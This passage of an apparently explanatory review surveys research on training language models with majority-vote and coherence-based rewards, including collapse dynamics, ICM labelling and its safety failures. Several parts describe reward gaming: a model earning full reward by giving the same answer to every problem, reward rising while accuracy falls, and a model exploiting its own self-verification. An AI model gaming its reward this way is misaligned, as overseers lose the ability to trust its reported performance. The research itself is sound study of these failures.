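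Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, also found that results depended on earlier training. Among the models they trained on 1,024 problems, majority voting produced lasting gains only in one specialised in mathematics. Self-certainty led to collapse in every setting. A Llama model that had failed to improve under majority voting did improve when the researchers first trained it on worked reasoning, but not when they first trained it on the final solutions alone.

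### The same answer to every question

A model can earn the full majority-vote reward without solving anything. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, give the example of a model that answers "0" to every mathematics problem. All its samples agree, so every solution earns a reward of 1. They propose a reward that also checks whether a solution's intermediate steps consistently point to its final answer. This makes the shortcut harder, but the reward still comes from the model's own probabilities.

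Rahman and colleagues found that a general-purpose Qwen model's accuracy on science questions improved for a while, then collapsed after 500 training steps as the model converged towards a single output. Sharpening the model's answers to each question separately can't explain this, because questions with different majority answers should still get different answers.

The number of training problems matters too. When He and colleagues trained the same model for 600 steps on sets of different sizes, it stayed stable with 32 or 128 problems. With 512 or more, the reward kept rising as accuracy fell.

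In October 2026, Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, proposed an explanation based on the parameters that problems share. In the simplest version, each problem has two possible answers, and the log-odds of one of them are

z = u + λv,

where u belongs to that problem alone, v is common to all problems, and λ is the strength of the shared influence. The shared part could be a bias towards a particular number or format. With N problems, each u receives only 1/N of the training signal, while v receives a contribution from every problem.

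For a majority vote among three samples, the average push on a problem's log-odds is proportional to p(1 − p)(2p − 1), where p is the probability of the first answer. Suppose half the problems give that answer a probability of 0.60 and the other half 0.40. Their pushes on v are 0.048 and −0.048, which cancel. If the whole model then shifts slightly towards the first answer by chance, raising the probabilities to 0.65 and 0.45, the pushes become 0.068 and −0.025, and the shift grows. This continues while the probabilities lie between about 0.21 and 0.79. Outside that range, a shared shift changes each problem's push in the opposite direction, which counteracts the shift.

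Whether the model collapses depends on which happens first. The individual problems may become confident enough to resist, or the shared tilt may become large enough to overturn their answers. Adding problems slows the first process but not the second. Ding calculates that the critical number of problems is roughly

ln(1/δ) / (λ²G),

where δ is the size of the initial tilt and G is larger for models that start out less confident.

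In one set of simulations, the majority answer was initially right on 80% of problems, and the threshold was about 536 problems. Accuracy stayed near 80% below the threshold. Above it, the answers to all the problems converged to the same one, and accuracy fell to chance despite the mostly correct start, while the reward approached its maximum.

Ding also trained a small neural network to judge whether the first three of six digits had a larger sum than the last three. A version designed to have no shared direction never collapsed, but it did collapse when a shared direction was added back. This is good evidence for the mechanism in a small network, but measurements taken before training did not reliably predict collapse. Predictions based on them put the probability of collapse on the correct side of 50% in 71% of cases and usually underestimated it. One network that was expected to be stable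 collapsed in 17 of 42 runs.

An obvious remedy is to reward the model for using both answers equally often across problems. This stopped the network from giving the same answer every time, but accuracy still fell to chance because its answers came to follow another shared pattern, unrelated to the task. A check for repeated answers would not have detected this failure.

### Wrong labels and small training sets

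In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested whether wrong majority answers cause the collapse. They trained three Qwen3 models on true answers, on majority answers, and on majority answers with the wrong ones masked. Training on all the majority answers improved the models at first, then quickly made them worse. Masking the wrong answers kept performance stable. Without masking, the majority answers became steadily less accurate before performance fell sharply, so each round of training used worse answers than the last.

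In Ding's model, a shared bias can turn a correct majority into a wrong one, so wrong labels may result from the drift as well as cause it. Masking interrupts the cycle either way, but it requires the true answers, so it is a diagnostic test and not a practical remedy.

Wang and colleagues' practical method obtains true answers for 20% of the training samples. It uses a classifier to estimate which majority answers are reliable. Among the doubtful ones, it selects those where a correction would change the training signal most and drops the rest. This did consistently better than majority voting alone. The choice of samples seems to matter, because correcting randomly chosen samples did not prevent collapse in an earlier test.

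Wrong labels do less general damage in a small training set. He and colleagues chose 32 problems on which the most common answer among 64 samples was wrong and made up more than 40% of the samples. After 100 training steps, the most common answer was still wrong on every problem, yet the model's scores on two separate sets of competition problems had improved. The researchers suggest that training on so few problems changes the model only locally. With an ordinary set of 32 problems, the KL divergence from the original model was only 0.057 after 600 steps, and with 512 problems it was about twice as large.

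They also trained the model directly on the 40 problems of a competition it was about to be tested on, without the answers. Accuracy rose on those problems and on another competition, with no collapse. They therefore call such test-time training a safe use of intrinsic rewards. The model did keep its general ability, but it still became more certain of false answers on the 32 problems where its majority answer was wrong.

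A reward can stay useful for longer if it relies on a check that is easier than the original task. He and colleagues had models combine given numbers into an expression with a target value, then judge whether their own expressions were correct. Checking an expression takes only arithmetic, which is easier than finding one. The model's verdicts became less accurate early in training as the model began to exploit them, but their accuracy then recovered, and the share of correct solutions kept rising. Popular misconceptions usually can't be checked this easily.

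### Choosing labels that fit together

A majority vote uses only the answers to one question. Internal coherence maximisation (ICM), which Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, introduced, uses the relations between questions. It takes a set of unlabelled claims and searches for the true/false labels that a base model finds most predictable from one another. The score for a complete set of labels is

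U = α × Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled claims) − number of contradictions,

where yᵢ is the label of claim xᵢ and α sets the weight of the first term, which Wen and colleagues call mutual predictability. For example, if the other labels mark honesty as more harmless than lying, the model should expect writing correct code to count as more harmless than cheating on tests.

The second term is necessary because labelling everything "true" is also very predictable. Suppose the model gives the correct labels an average probability of 0.7. After a long run of "true" labels, it might give the next "true" 0.97, so the useless labelling would get the higher score. A simple rule, such as that two different answers to a mathematics problem can't both be right, makes that labelling contradictory. Without such a rule, the search almost always gave every example the same label when comparing chatbot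 responses, but rarely did on TruthfulQA.

The search starts with about eight randomly labelled examples. At each step, it picks a claim, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability given the other labels, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score improves. Early on, it sometimes keeps a change that lowers the score, to avoid getting stuck at a poor solution. Starting with eight wrong labels caused only a moderate drop in accuracy on TruthfulQA, since later steps could correct them. When every example started with a random label, the search often got stuck at a poor solution.

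Wen and colleagues then trained Llama base models on the resulting labels and compared them with models trained on other labels:

| Task | ICM labels | Reference labels | GPT-4o labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth of answers in TruthfulQA | 90.9% | 92.0% | 81.9% |
| Correctness of mathematics solutions | 77.0% | 78.1% | 75.1% |
| Better of two chatbot responses | 68.0% | 65.5% | 65.2% |
| Gender of a blog post's author | 79.7% | 80.5% | 77.0% |

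Each reference label for a chatbot response came from one human annotator, and the other reference labels were the benchmarks' own answers. People asked to guess writers' gender were right only 60% of the time, so ICM drew out an ability that human labels would have captured poorly.

The team also used ICM to train a reward model for an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant scored as well as one trained with Anthropic's production-quality human labels. It did better on chat and safety, and worse on mathematics and coding. Another reward model graded both assistants, so the comparison measures general quality as that model scores it and provides little evidence about factual accuracy.

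The TruthfulQA result is impressive but hard to interpret. True answers in that benchmark have a typical wording, and labels based partly on that wording would also be highly predictable and mostly correct. The mathematics result is harder to explain this way.

ICM's remaining errors are probably not random. When Wen and colleagues made labels with the same overall accuracy but randomly placed errors, models learned less from them. They suspect that ICM's labels more closely match the model's own understanding of the task. If so, some of the errors in the labels will follow patterns already present in the model, and training on the labels could reinforce those patterns.

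### Features that stand out more than truth

ICM can only find a concept that the model already connects with the task. To show this, Wen and colleagues built pairs of poems and counted whichever one mentioned the sun as better. They told the model only to judge which poem was better, and ICM was no more accurate than guessing.

On factual questions, the model may have a concept of truth, but some other feature may be more prominent. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested this with several methods that use no labels for the target task. Instead of ICM, they used a related method that needs less compute and that earlier work had found about equally accurate. In this method, the model labels examples repeatedly, with its previous labels as worked examples in the prompt. They also tested probes,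 some trained without labels and others on an easier labelled task.

In one experiment, the methods chose between a correct and an incorrect mathematics solution. Adding a statement to the prompt that a character agreed with one solution, chosen at random, lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Adding extra punctuation to a random solution usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing its tense usually changed it by less than 2. The model's tendency to follow a stated belief can therefore make a method less accurate even if the method never trains on human approval.

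A second experiment used political statements that fact-checkers had rated. The prompt asked whether each statement was true, but nearly every method produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. The only exceptions were some probes that combined many directions in the model's activations. Labels based on political leaning fit together well, even though they don't measure accuracy.

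The other two challenges concern what the training set contains:

- **Unbalanced examples.** The methods had to separate malicious computer commands from safe ones. When at least 99% of the training examples were safe, no method that relied on them had an AUROC above 0.75. A probe trained on a separate, easy task reached 0.87 with a 70-billion-parameter model, but only 0.67 with a smaller one.
- **Questions without a factual answer.** The researchers mixed mathematics claims with statements of political values. Good scores would be confident about the mathematics and close to neutral about the values. Every method was nearly as confident about the values as about the mathematics.

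Imbalanced training data did not always hurt, as some probes did as well or better when all the mathematics solutions in the training set were wrong, but worse when all were right. Combining several probes, or adding labels from an easier task, helped in some cases but did not reliably solve any of the challenges. Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures could go unnoticed, because people would use these methods mainly when they don't have the right answers.

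### Does coherence favour the truth?

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, offer a theoretical defence of these methods. They argue that the missing supervision is already in the pretrained model, and that looking for answers that fit together brings it out. They define the coherence of a set of answers as

log₂ P(a₁) + log₂ P(a₂ | a₁) + log₂ P(a₃ | a₁, a₂) + …,

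which is the logarithm of the joint probability of the whole set. With the sign reversed, it is the number of bits needed to encode the answers using the model. ICM is a close variant that predicts each label from all the others, including later ones.

Suppose a model answers two questions about Australia, with these joint probabilities:

| | Parliament meets in Canberra | Parliament meets in Sydney |
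|---|---|---|
| **Capital is Canberra** | 0.43 | 0.02 |
| **Capital is Sydney** | 0.35 | 0.20 |

When asked only about the capital, the model gives Sydney a probability of 0.55 and Canberra 0.45. But the most probable pair of answers names Canberra both times. Coherence corrects the error because the model has learned a related fact. If the training text had linked Sydney more strongly with both roles, the same procedure would have selected two false answers. The defence therefore works only if pretraining makes sets of mutually supporting falsehoods less probable than the corresponding truths.

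Qiu and colleagues prove that, when some labelled examples are available, a method that prefers answers with a short description gets the best guaranteed accuracy, in a particular worst-case bound, if its prior is as close as possible to the distribution that generates the correct answers. They treat a pretrained model as the best available prior. They note that maximising a lower bound doesn't make a method the best in practice, and they have not compared it directly with alternatives. The claim that coherence works without a separate term for labelled examples is a conjecture.

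The theorem's conclusion may also not hold for real models. Pretraining brings a model close to the distribution of what people write. On a question with a popular misconception, that distribution can be far from the distribution of correct answers, and the theorem then gives no reason to expect the coherent answer to be true.

Their experiments give the defence some support. They had GPT-5 write both honest solutions and deliberately wrong but convincing ones to groups of related mathematics problems. A tiny model, Qwen3-0.6B, gave the deceptive solutions higher probabilities when it scored them one at a time. But the honest solutions made one another more predictable, and a score based on this separated honest from deceptive solutions much better than the individual probabilities did.

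In another experiment, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct repeatedly revised its answers to 100 school mathematics problems, using its other answers as context. Average accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6% over 40 rounds. Relying only on the latest answers sometimes led to collapse, so the researchers generated half of the new answers using the original context. Accuracy in each run's best round averaged 45.9%, but picking that round requires knowing the right answers.

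The sun poems are consistent with the defence, because nothing in pretraining would make the researchers' preference a likely standard for good poetry. Giving every claim the same label is a greater difficulty, because that pattern is predictable to the pretrained model and only an added rule excludes it. The political statements are the clearest counterexample. Labels based on political leaning would fit together even if coherent falsehoods were rare, because "true" would have a different meaning.

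The deceptive mathematics solutions are a fairly easy test of whether truth is more coherent than falsehood. According to the experiment's description, GPT-5 had to make each solution convincing, but its errors did not have to support one another. A harder test would apply the same false rule across a group of problems. Krestnikov's small models mostly showed no preference for true rules over false ones applied this way, but real pretraining text may connect true rules to enough other facts to make the true solutions more coherent.
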